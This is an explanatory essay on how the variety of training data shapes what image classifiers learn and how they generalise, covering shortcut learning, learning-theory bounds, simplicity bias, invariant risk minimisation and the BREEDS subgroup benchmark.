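# How the variety of training data affects what a classifier learns and how well it generalises

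## Labelled examples, concepts and kinds of generalisation

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. In supervised learning, people collect example inputs, attach the correct label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the labels. Nobody writes the classification rule by hand, so the examples are the program's only source of information about what belongs in each class. If they cover only part of a class, the resulting rule may work only on that part.

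How well the rule carries over to other inputs depends partly on the variety of the training data, meaning the number of different kinds of example in a class's training set rather than the total number of examples. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell dogs from cats, and all the dogs in its training photographs happen to be poodles. It may be nearly perfect on new photographs of poodles and cats, but we can't tell from that how it will classify a Dalmatian.

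### From examples to a rule

A classifier is a function f that predicts the label y of an input x. Training starts from a large family of candidate functions. For a neural network, which may have millions of adjustable numbers, the family contains one function for each possible setting of those numbers. A loss, ℓ(f(x), y), measures how far the output f(x) is from the correct label y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Networks usually train on a smoother loss that depends on how much probability the output assigns to the correct label.

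Ideally one would minimise the expected loss over everything the classifier will ever meet, but nobody can compute that. Training minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This is usually called empirical risk minimisation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, do it with the usual method, stochastic gradient descent. The procedure takes a small batch of examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the loss on that batch, changes all the numbers slightly in those directions, and repeats.

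Every photograph has equal weight in the average loss, so a breed that supplies one photograph in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of it. A breed with no photographs contributes nothing, so a function that labels every Dalmatian "cat" can still have zero loss on the poodle-only set.

The standard check after training does not catch this either. Developers hold back a random sample of the collection and measure the classifier's accuracy on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this check as supporting a claim about average performance on future data from the training distribution. If every dog in the collection is a poodle, every dog in the held-back sample is too, so the check does not measure accuracy on other breeds.

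### What the label leaves open

The training procedure represents each label as a number, say 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, so renaming the "dog" label "poodle" would not change the result. For a classifier, the learned concept is the set of inputs to which it gives a label, whatever the people who chose the label meant by it. Research on learning concepts from labelled examples is older than modern neural networks. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) describe a trainer who presents positive and negative instances of a concept, marked as such, to a learner that has to recover the generalisation behind them.

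Many concepts fit the poodle-only set equally well. The rules "has a curly coat", "is a poodle" and "is a dog" all separate the poodles from the cats without error (leaving aside the few curly-coated breeds of cat). Because the program has only two labels, the first two rules label a Dalmatian "cat", while the third labels it "dog". The rule "is anything other than a cat" also fits the set and labels the Dalmatian correctly, but it would also label a horse "dog".

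Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example of a network learning one of several rules that fit its training data. The training images showed stars and moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The two classes could be told apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple three-layer network learned position. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer went with shape. Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training distribution but relies on a feature that does not define the class. "Curly coat" and "poodle" are both shortcuts for "dog". A classifier that used "curly coat" would also accept sheep, while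 one that used "poodle" would accept only dogs but miss most of them.

When several rules fit the examples equally well, something other than the examples must determine which one a classifier learns. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the examples. This is now called inductive bias, and it includes the network's design, the training procedure, and any earlier training on other data. In the star-and-moon case, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the shortcut that the simpler network learned. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that deliberately train several different rules on one set of examples, in the hope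 that one of them is the intended rule. Using the second-best choice of architecture and prior training instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, so the results still depended on inductive bias even when the methods produced more candidate rules.

D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that were identical except for the random seed, which sets, among other things, the starting values of a network's parameters. The networks were about equally accurate on held-out data but performed differently on tests that went beyond it, in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many such equally accurate predictors. They distinguish this from cases where a classifier needs the wrong rule to get the best possible score, as when surgeons have drawn ink around the skin lesions they judged cancerous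 and the classifier has to use the ink. The poodle set looks mostly like a case of underspecification, because it is consistent with "is a dog" but doesn't favour that rule over its rivals. If one training run produces a classifier that handles Dalmatians well, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next run will too.

The same poodle photographs can produce quite different concepts of "dog", depending on the other classes in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that discriminative learning uses any feature that is enough to separate the classes it is given. Fur would be enough to tell dogs from cars. Muzzle length may be enough to tell them from cats, but it would be nearly useless for telling them from wolves, so the classifier would have to learn finer differences in build or coat, or an incidental cue such as a collar.

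Adding examples that are not dogs can therefore sometimes correct the concept. Photographs of curly-coated sheep labelled "not a dog" eliminate the curly-coat rule. They do not eliminate the rule "is a poodle", which already classifies sheep, wolves and all other animals that are not dogs correctly. Examples from outside the class can eliminate only rules that are too wide, so eliminating a rule as narrow as "is a poodle" requires dogs of other breeds.

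### Variety and quantity

Two training sets could each contain 10,000 photographs of dogs, one with only poodles and the other with 100 photographs of each of 100 breeds, including poodles. The rule "is a poodle" would make no errors on the first set, or on a million more photographs of poodles. On the mixed set it would misclassify 9,900 of the 10,000 dogs, so training would quickly move away from it. Some narrow rules, such as "is one of these 100 breeds", also fit the mixed set, but a network would need a rather odd inductive bias to learn one.

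*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that, for real image collections, changing only the size of a training set while holding its distribution constant does not affect effective robustness, which is the part of a model's accuracy on shifted data that its ordinary accuracy does not predict. More examples still usually raise ordinary accuracy, and accuracy on shifted data tends to rise with it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that training on more diverse data was the only intervention that helped against several natural shifts. Some models with 100 times the standard amount of training data gained no robustness. The large collections in that comparison differed from the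 standard one in both size and variety, so the comparison alone does not show how much each contributed.

Variety is also more than one quantity. Photographs of dogs can differ in:

- the subgroup within the class, here the breed
- the viewpoint and the pose
- the background
- the style, as between photographs, sketches and cartoons
- the place and time
- the camera or other recording device

Photographs of a hundred breeds in front of the same studio wall vary in breed but not in background. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) formalise this kind of difference in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They describe each image by a list of attributes, one of which is the label, and assume that the mix of attributes changes between training and test but the way attributes produce an image does not. Six attributes with ten values each make a million combinations, more than most collections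 could cover, so classifiers normally have to extrapolate in some way even when their training data is varied.

### Five things that can be new

"Generalisation" covers several different demands on a classifier, and success at one need not carry over to another.

| What is new in the test | Dogs in training | Dogs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual examples | Poodles | Other poodles, in similar photographs |
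| The proportions of known subgroups | 95% poodles, 5% Dalmatians | Half poodles, half Dalmatians |
| The subgroup | Poodles and terriers | Dalmatians |
| The domain | Photographs | Sketches |
| The combination of familiar factors | Poodles on grass, Dalmatians on sofas | Poodles on sofas, Dalmatians on grass |

Every row except the first describes an out-of-distribution test, in which the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. A domain is a group of inputs that share a style or origin, such as sketches. It usually includes inputs from several classes, whereas a breed belongs to only one class.

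Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, write both the training and the test distribution as mixtures. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d and enters training with a weight q_d:

P_train = Σ q_d(train) × P_d  P_test = Σ q_d(test) × P_d

When the test contains known subgroups in new proportions, each of them also appears in the training data. Some may be rare there, and their examples can be given more weight. When the test contains an unseen subgroup or domain, the training data has no examples of it to reweight. Some problems combine the two cases. The satellite images in *WILDS* come from the same regions of the world in training and test, in different proportions, but the test images come from later years.

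Papers define "subpopulation shift" differently. Koh and colleagues reserve the term for groups that are present in training. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, apply it to test subgroups that are absent from training, as in their example in the table's third row. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use it for both, and also for classes of unequal size and for spurious correlations, where an attribute is correlated with the label in training but not in the test data. The wide sense is convenient as long as writers state with each claim whether the test subgroups appeared in training.

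New combinations of features are easy to overlook because each feature is familiar on its own. In an example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), the training images contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, and the task is to name the shape. The test contains all nine pairings of colour and shape in equal numbers. A classifier that relies only on colour would label every training image correctly but only three of the nine pairings in the test, the same accuracy as guessing.

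In Wiles and colleagues' version of the unseen-subgroup problem, the training data must contain at least two values of the attribute that defines the subgroups. If poodles and terriers are both labelled "dog", a classifier can learn to disregard breed, because breed varies while the label stays the same. A training set whose only dogs are poodles has no such variation, so it falls outside their definition of the problem. Any success on Dalmatians must then come from the network's inductive bias, from earlier training on other images, or from the contrast with cats.

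### Measures of success

Source accuracy is the share of correct answers on new data from the training distribution, and target accuracy is the share on data from the shifted distribution. For example, the poodle-trained classifier might have a source accuracy of 95% on held-out poodles and cats, and a target accuracy of 60% when other dog breeds replace the poodles.

Santurkar and colleagues use relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. Here it is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. It allows a fairer comparison between training methods that also change source accuracy. On its own it can be misleading, because guessing by coin toss between two equally common labels gives 50% accuracy on both tests and so a perfect relative accuracy of 1.

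Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst. If a classifier gets 99% of 900 poodles right and 40% of 100 Dalmatians, its average accuracy is 93.1% and its worst-group accuracy is 40%. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap with Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the background to the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. A network with standard training averaged 97.3% on the test set but reached only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, although it had fitted all four almost perfectly in training.

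Worst-group accuracy depends on someone having named the right groups, and a named group can contain subgroups of its own. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the minority group of Waterbirds, most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy. The paper still reports average and worst-group accuracy as its two measures. Yang and colleagues also found that improving worst-group accuracy can lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of inputs the classifier labels "dog" that really are dogs), so a single number is a poor basis for choosing a model.

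Effective robustness is the hardest of these measures to read. Taori and colleagues start from two models. Model A scores 80% on the source test and 75% on the target; model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the target data, but it also started ten points higher and lost fourteen. To allow for the different starting points, they plot source against target accuracy for many ordinary models, fit a trend β, and define

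effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

Suppose the trend predicts a target accuracy of 70% for a model at 80%, and 82% for a model at 90%. Then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B has an effective robustness of −6 points.

The reliability of the result depends on the trend line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) explains that the line is straight after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and that the original method uses a single source test set. The paper fits one line to models trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and another to models trained on a different collection. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses only models trained from scratch on the source data as its reference. Figures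 from papers that use different reference models are not directly comparable.

Effective robustness can also rise while the classifier gets worse. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the change in target accuracy caused by an intervention (which is different from relative accuracy). An intervention that raises target accuracy from 75% to 77% has a relative robustness of +2 points. On one test with video frames, networks trained to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Among those built on ResNet-50, a common network design, target accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than without that training.

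## What learning theory guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that works out how accurate a rule learned from examples will be on new inputs. Its basic results show that, with enough examples, a rule that fits them all is very probably accurate. This guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples. Later results extend it to other distributions by assuming something about how the distributions are related. If a classifier is trained only on poodles and then given Dalmatians, those assumptions are either false or impossible to check without photographs of Dalmatians.

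### How many examples are enough

Suppose a training procedure chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, at least one of which is perfect. Call a rule bad if its error rate, on the distribution that supplies the examples, is above ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that even one of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ, and solving for m, gives

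m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε.

If 20 yes-or-no choices specify a rule, there are |H| = 2^20 possible rules, or about a million. For ε = δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the bound is 338 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples, while halving ε doubles the total.

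The guarantee does not extend to Dalmatians if every dog in the distribution is a poodle. The rule "is a poodle" makes no errors on that distribution, so it is not a bad rule in the sense of the proof, and the bound gives no number of examples that would eliminate it.

No theorem can guarantee accuracy on Dalmatians from photographs of poodles and cats alone. Suppose two customers supply the same poodle and cat photographs, but one wants a dog detector and the other a poodle detector. The names of the labels don't affect training, so the same random seed gives both customers the same classifier. Whenever its label for a Dalmatian is right for one customer, it is wrong for the other, so its two error rates on Dalmatians add up to 100%. Any guarantee about Dalmatians must therefore depend on something outside the data, such as an assumption about inductive bias.

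The bound is also weak for subgroups that are present but rare. A rule with 5% error overall could be wrong about every Dalmatian if Dalmatians are 5% of the inputs. An overall error of ε allows an error of up to ε/s on a subgroup that makes up a share s of the inputs. To guarantee at most 10% error on Dalmatians when they are 4% of the inputs, ε must be 0.004, which raises the number of examples required from 338 to 4,215. If they are 2% of the inputs, the number is 8,430. More data can compensate for a subgroup's rarity, but the number of examples required grows without limit as the share approaches zero.

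The assumptions behind these figures do not hold for real image classifiers. Twelve photographs of the same poodle on the same afternoon are not twelve independent examples, and some photographs are too blurred for any rule to be perfect. The family of rules is also enormous. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, for which the formula requires about 444 million examples. Even when the training and test distributions match, the bound is far too pessimistic for networks, which often do well with many fewer examples.

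### A bound for a different test distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for a classifier that learns from a source distribution and then faces a different target distribution. For any rule h in a family H that sorts inputs into two classes,

target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The source error is the error rate of h on the training distribution. The middle term is half of a divergence between the two distributions. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and the middle term is the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. It is large when no rule in H works well on both distributions, as would happen if the people labelling one collection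 counted dingoes as dogs and the people labelling the other did not.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. The share of disagreements on the target exceeds the share on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the source and target errors of h*, which sum to λ.

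For the poodle classifier, let the source be half poodles and half cats, and the target half Dalmatians and half cats, with the cats drawn from the same distribution in both. "Is a poodle" and "is a dog" never disagree on the source, but they disagree on every Dalmatian, and so on half of the target. Half the divergence is therefore 0.5. It can't be larger, whatever other rules H contains, because the cats are the same in both. λ is 0, since "is a dog" is perfect on both distributions. Both rules have zero source error, so the bound limits the target error of each to 50%. Their actual target errors are 50% for "is a poodle" and 0% for "is a dog".

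More poodle photographs would give a better estimate of the source error but would not change the divergence or λ, which depend only on the two distributions and the family of rules. Changing the mixture of dogs would reduce the divergence. If Dalmatians make up a share r of the training dogs, half the divergence falls to (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.5, the bound for "is a dog" is 25%. The bound for "is a poodle" is still 50%, but half of that is now source error, which can be detected both in training and on an ordinary held-back sample.

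One can estimate such a divergence without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate that classifier is, the further apart the distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, classified as positive or negative, with clothing as the target and other types of product as sources. Sources at a greater estimated distance gave higher target error, as the theory suggests. But the numerical values were of little use. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate expected from a coin toss. The researchers say their curves are not meant as stand-ins for the true error. They also treated λ as negligible. That is plausible for reviews, since positive words are mostly positive whatever the product, but checking it would take labelled target data.

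The same paper has a second bound, for training on a mixture of source and target examples, which gives some idea of how useful off-target data is. With values close to those of the review data, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source data once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, even if the supply of source data is infinite. This figure is specific to that setting and describes the bound rather than measured error. In the paper's tests, adding source reviews also stopped helping once there were enough target reviews.

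### How common a subgroup must be before the rule changes

So far we have assumed that the learner can use "is a dog" as a perfect rule. Real visual features usually predict the label imperfectly, so a shortcut may be worth using even when the training data contain exceptions to it.

Suppose a classifier can use two features, muzzle shape and coat curl, and dogs and cats are equally common in training. Nine in ten dogs and one in ten cats have a dog-like muzzle, independently of coat, so classifying by muzzle shape is right 90% of the time in both classes. Classifying by coat curl is right for every poodle and every cat, since no cat is curly. The other training dogs, a share p, are short-haired, and the coat rule classifies all of them as cats.

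A learner that can use only one feature picks the one with the lower error rate. Using muzzle shape misclassifies 10% of all inputs. Using coat curl misclassifies p/2 of them, because dogs are half of the inputs and a fraction p of dogs are short-haired. The learner therefore uses coat curl when p is below 0.2, and gets 0% of short-haired dogs right. When p is above 0.2, it uses muzzle shape and gets 90% of them right.

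A learner that uses both features switches earlier. It labels every curly animal a dog and every straight-coated animal with a cat-like muzzle a cat. The difficult inputs are straight-coated animals with dog-like muzzles. They include 0.9p of the dogs and 0.1 of the cats, so "dog" becomes the better answer when 0.9p > 0.1, or p > 1/9. Accuracy on short-haired dogs again rises from 0% to 90%, but cats with dog-like muzzles are now misclassified, so accuracy on cats falls from 100% to 90%. Accuracy on poodles stays at 100%.

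| Short-haired share of training dogs | One feature: overall accuracy | One feature: short-haired dogs | Two features: overall accuracy | Two features: short-haired dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 15% | 92.5% | 0% | 94.25% | 90% |
| 25% | 90% | 90% | 93.75% | 90% |

Overall accuracy, measured on new inputs from the training distribution, is highest in the first row, where both learners misclassify every short-haired dog. At 10%, neither learner is short of examples. A set of a million photographs would contain 50,000 short-haired dogs, and minimising the average error would still mean misclassifying all of them, because classifying them correctly would cause even more errors on cats. Raising the proportion of short-haired dogs or giving each of their photographs more weight in the loss would change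 the result.

The switch is sudden only in the final label. A well-fitted two-feature classifier that outputs probabilities would give a straight-coated animal with a dog-like muzzle a 31% probability of being a dog at p = 0.05, 47% at p = 0.10 and 57% at p = 0.15. So a few short-haired dogs change what the classifier learns even when they are too few to change any label. A developer who noticed this could lower the threshold for "dog" below 50% and accept the extra errors on cats.

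The example also shows why an upper bound on error doesn't predict failure. Suppose H contains only the two one-feature rules, the training dogs are all poodles, and the target dogs are all short-haired. The rules disagree on 10% of the source and 50% of the target, so half the divergence is 0.4. The muzzle-shape rule has the lower combined error, 0.1 + 0.1, so λ is 0.2.

| Rule | Source error | Upper bound on target error | Actual target error |
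|---|---|---|---|
| Coat curl | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Muzzle shape | 10% | 70% | 10% |

Both bounds are correct, but the rule with the worse bound performs much better on the target. The divergence and λ are the same for every rule in the family, so their bounds differ only in source error. A high bound therefore means that some rule in the family could have a large target error. Whether the rule that training selects has such an error depends on inductive bias, which the bound doesn't take into account.

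### Simplicity bias

Both learners in the example choose the rule that minimises error, however complicated it is. Neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent often settle on simple rules instead. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this tendency in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which a feature's simplicity can be measured exactly, by the smallest number of straight pieces a class boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. A feature whose positive values all belong to one class and whose negative values all belong to the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

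In several of the datasets, every feature predicted the label perfectly, so a network could have used any of them or all of them together. Shuffling one feature's values across the test examples breaks its link with the label, which shows whether a network relied on it. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one.

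They repeated this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. In one class a zero always appeared above a car, and in the other a one appeared above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit rather than the vehicle, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

In their most surprising experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features still predicted it perfectly. Networks of six sizes used the simple feature anyway and reached about 94 to 95% test accuracy. With that feature removed, networks of the same sizes learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100%. So the networks had the capacity and the data to learn the better features, but the presence of an easy one kept them from doing so.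 Searching over training settings such as the learning rate did not help.

If coat curl is easier for a network to learn than muzzle shape, the network might keep using it well past p = 1/9 or even p = 0.2. If muzzle outline is easier, the bias towards simple features would help. It is hard to say which is the case, because nobody has listed the features in a dog photograph and how complex each one is. Shah and colleagues prove their result for one small network on one kind of artificial data, demonstrate it on the other datasets they built, and only conjecture that it holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on partly synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden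 layer, which are much smaller than modern image classifiers. The extreme form of the bias is well supported on constructed data, but it remains a plausible, unproven explanation for why classifiers learn shortcuts from ordinary photographs.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can also worsen performance on some groups even when all groups are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for the model than others. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of poodles and Dalmatians may be less accurate on one breed than the other.

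One response is to train a second classifier that fits the training data but disagrees with the first on unlabelled inputs. Benoit and colleagues tested two such methods on images that pair a digit with a vehicle. One method worked best when all the unlabelled images reversed the training pairing, and the other when half of them matched it. Away from its best mixture, each could lose as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy. If all the unlabelled images keep the training pairing, both methods do no better than chance, because the same digits always appear with the same vehicles. Both methods therefore still need varied data, although it need not be labelled.

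### Several training environments

Instead of treating all the photographs as one collection, a developer can keep track of where each came from. Each source, such as a breeder's website or an animal shelter, is then a separate training environment with its own distribution. (The literature uses "environment" and "domain" almost interchangeably.)

A classifier that does well in every training environment is guaranteed to do well in some new ones. Suppose the test distribution is a mixture of the training environments in unknown proportions, and the correct labels don't depend on the environment. The classifier's error on the mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the separate environments, so it can't exceed the worst of them. A classifier with at most 5% error on poodles, on terriers and on huskies has at most 5% error on any mixture of the three. The set of all mixtures of the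 training distributions is called their convex hull.

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, extend this to distributions outside the hull. When labels don't depend on the environment, their bound on the error in an unseen environment has three parts: the weighted average error on the training environments, the largest divergence between any two of them, and γ, the divergence between the unseen environment and the closest mixture. A more diverse set of training environments has a larger hull, so a new environment is more likely to lie inside it, where γ is zero. But adding a very unusual environment can also increase the largest divergence between training environments, which raises the bound. Their method tries to reduce this divergence by learning a representation of the images in which the environments are hard to tell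 apart.

*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still bases its bound on the same result about mixtures and adds a term that encourages a wide margin between classes.

The theorem is hard to apply to breeds because no mixture of poodle, terrier and husky photographs contains a photograph of a Dalmatian. γ can still be small if the rules in the family can't distinguish Dalmatians from the training dogs, for instance because they use only the outline of the head. A large network can easily distinguish them by their spots, so γ is large for a family of such networks. The theorem would cover a new breed as lying "between" the known ones only if the representation removed most of the differences between breeds.

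Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, compared this theory with measured errors. They use a similar bound, and call data out-of-distribution only when its divergence from every training mixture is above a threshold. In one experiment they trained networks to tell birds from cats, using upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees, and then tested them at other angles. As the training set grew, the error fell for small rotations, but for large ones it did not fall steadily and sometimes rose. Blurring the images gave a similar pattern. When they trained networks on sketches and paintings, the error on cartoons fell steeply as they added images, but for some other combinations of styles it hardly changed.

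These results fit the idea that distance from the training mixture matters. They don't confirm the bound, because error can fall even when the bound stays high. Between two collections of ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, error fell steadily in both directions. Zhang and colleagues say this may be because the two distributions don't differ much, but without an independent measure of the difference, that explanation would fit almost any result.

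### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

A learner can also use environments to identify shortcuts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM, 2019) proposes learning a representation of the inputs for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. This is meant to exclude features whose relation to the label changes between environments.

The coat-and-muzzle example shows why this might work. Suppose short-haired dogs are 10% of the dogs in one collection and 50% in another. An animal with a straight coat is a dog with probability 9% in the first and 33% in the second, so the best way to use the coat differs between them. An animal with a dog-like muzzle is a dog with probability 90% in both. Comparing the collections therefore shows that muzzle shape is the stable feature, even though coat curl is more accurate in the first collection. But the collections have to differ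 in the property that will change later. If the only dogs in all ten collections are poodles, a straight coat means "cat" in every collection, and coat curl looks stable too.

The general theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation, although the paper reports that two were often enough in its experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper result on how many are needed in a specific model. Each input in this model combines invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with environmental features, whose average values for each class change between environments. All the features follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment and knows which environment every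 example came from.

When the input is a linear function of these features, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features if and only if E > d_e, where E is the number of training environments and d_e is the number of environmental dimensions. With 50 environmental dimensions, for example, at least 51 environments are needed. Roughly, each environment removes one degree of freedom from how the learner can combine environmental features, so with too few environments, at least one combination still looks stable in all of them. This combination also lowers the training error, so the optimisation favours it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a solution that uses only environmental features can even do better in training than the intended one.

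The successes with two environments don't contradict this, because a particular experiment may have very few features that vary. Photographs probably have a great many, such as coat colour, coat length, size, ear shape, collars, lawns and lighting. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the environmental dimensions to far outnumber the environments in complex data.

Their result for non-linear functions, which is the relevant case for images, is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and all the features everywhere else. On the training data, it differs from the ideal predictor on only a tiny fraction of examples, which shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental dimensions grows. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data, and if the relation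 between the environmental features and the label has reversed strongly enough, it is wrong almost every time. This proves that such a predictor exists and that the IRM objective can't reliably exclude it, but not that training would find it. A network biased towards simple rules might well not learn a rule with such an elaborate exception.

Training environments that roughly cover the range of possible environments would exclude it. But as Rosenfeld and colleagues note, ordinary training on the pooled data should then do just as well, so in this case the guarantee comes from the variety of the data and the special objective adds little.

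In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) list several possible reasons why invariance methods have disappointed on real datasets, including the need for many environments, non-linearity and the difficulty of the optimisation. They argue instead for a classifier that relies on many unreliable features, so that no single one matters much. In their example, the training dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. The test image is a brown dog on grass. A model that uses shape and background gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it predicts cow. Another that uses shape and fur gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it predicts camel. Averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly predicts dog. They found real cases of this kind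 when they averaged the parameters of a broadly pre-trained model with those of a version trained further on ImageNet.

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that combining several independently trained networks left them all dependent on the simplest feature. Averaging probably helped here because the models had already learned different features, partly thanks to different training data. The cancellation also depends on the misleading features favouring different wrong classes. If the only classes were "dog" and "cat", a Dalmatian's straight coat and unfamiliar colouring would both count towards "cat", and averaging the two models would not correct the error.

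## Experiments that train on some subgroups and test on others

One way to measure how well a classifier generalises to unfamiliar subgroups is to withhold some subgroups of a class, such as certain breeds of dog, from training and then test on them. Santurkar and colleagues did this on a large scale in BREEDS, a set of four classification tasks that use photographs from ImageNet. A standard network, ResNet-50, correctly labelled about 90% of new photographs of subgroups it had trained on, but only 42% to 62% of photographs of withheld subgroups.

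### How BREEDS groups and splits ImageNet

An experiment of this kind needs two labels for every photograph, one for the class and one for the subgroup, and few collections have both. Photographing the test breeds separately would also bring in new cameras and photographers, so it would be hard to tell whether the new breeds or the new photography had lowered accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues avoided both problems by using ImageNet's thousand classes, many as narrow as a single dog breed, as the subgroups. They grouped similar classes into superclasses and trained networks to predict only the superclass.

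ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, but many of WordNet's own categories make little sense as superclasses for images. "Umbrella" and "roof" both come under "covering", though they look nothing alike. Categories at the same depth can also differ greatly in breadth, and the branch for "dog" is 25 times as large as the branch for "cat". Some entries have several parents, which puts the same photographs into more than one superclass. In an earlier grouping made by automatically clustering WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes.

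Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract entries such as "covering" and attached the entries below them elsewhere. They also moved entries up or down until those at the same depth were about equally specific, gave each entry a single parent, and dropped the ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere.

To make a task, they chose a depth in the edited hierarchy, took the superclasses at that depth, and sampled the same number of subgroups for each. They then split each superclass's subgroups at random into two equal halves, one for the source data and one for the target data. The halves have no subgroups in common, but the list of possible labels is the same for both. Entity-13 and Entity-30 draw on the whole hierarchy, Living-17 covers living things, and Non-living-26 covers objects. The number in each name is the number of classes. Five of the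 classes in Living-17 are:

| Class | Subgroups in training | Subgroups in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| Domestic cat | Tiger cat, Egyptian cat | Persian cat, Siamese cat |
| Fox | Arctic fox, grey fox | Kit fox, red fox |
| Wolf | Red wolf, coyote | Timber wolf, white wolf |
| Bear | Sloth bear, American black bear | Polar bear, brown bear |

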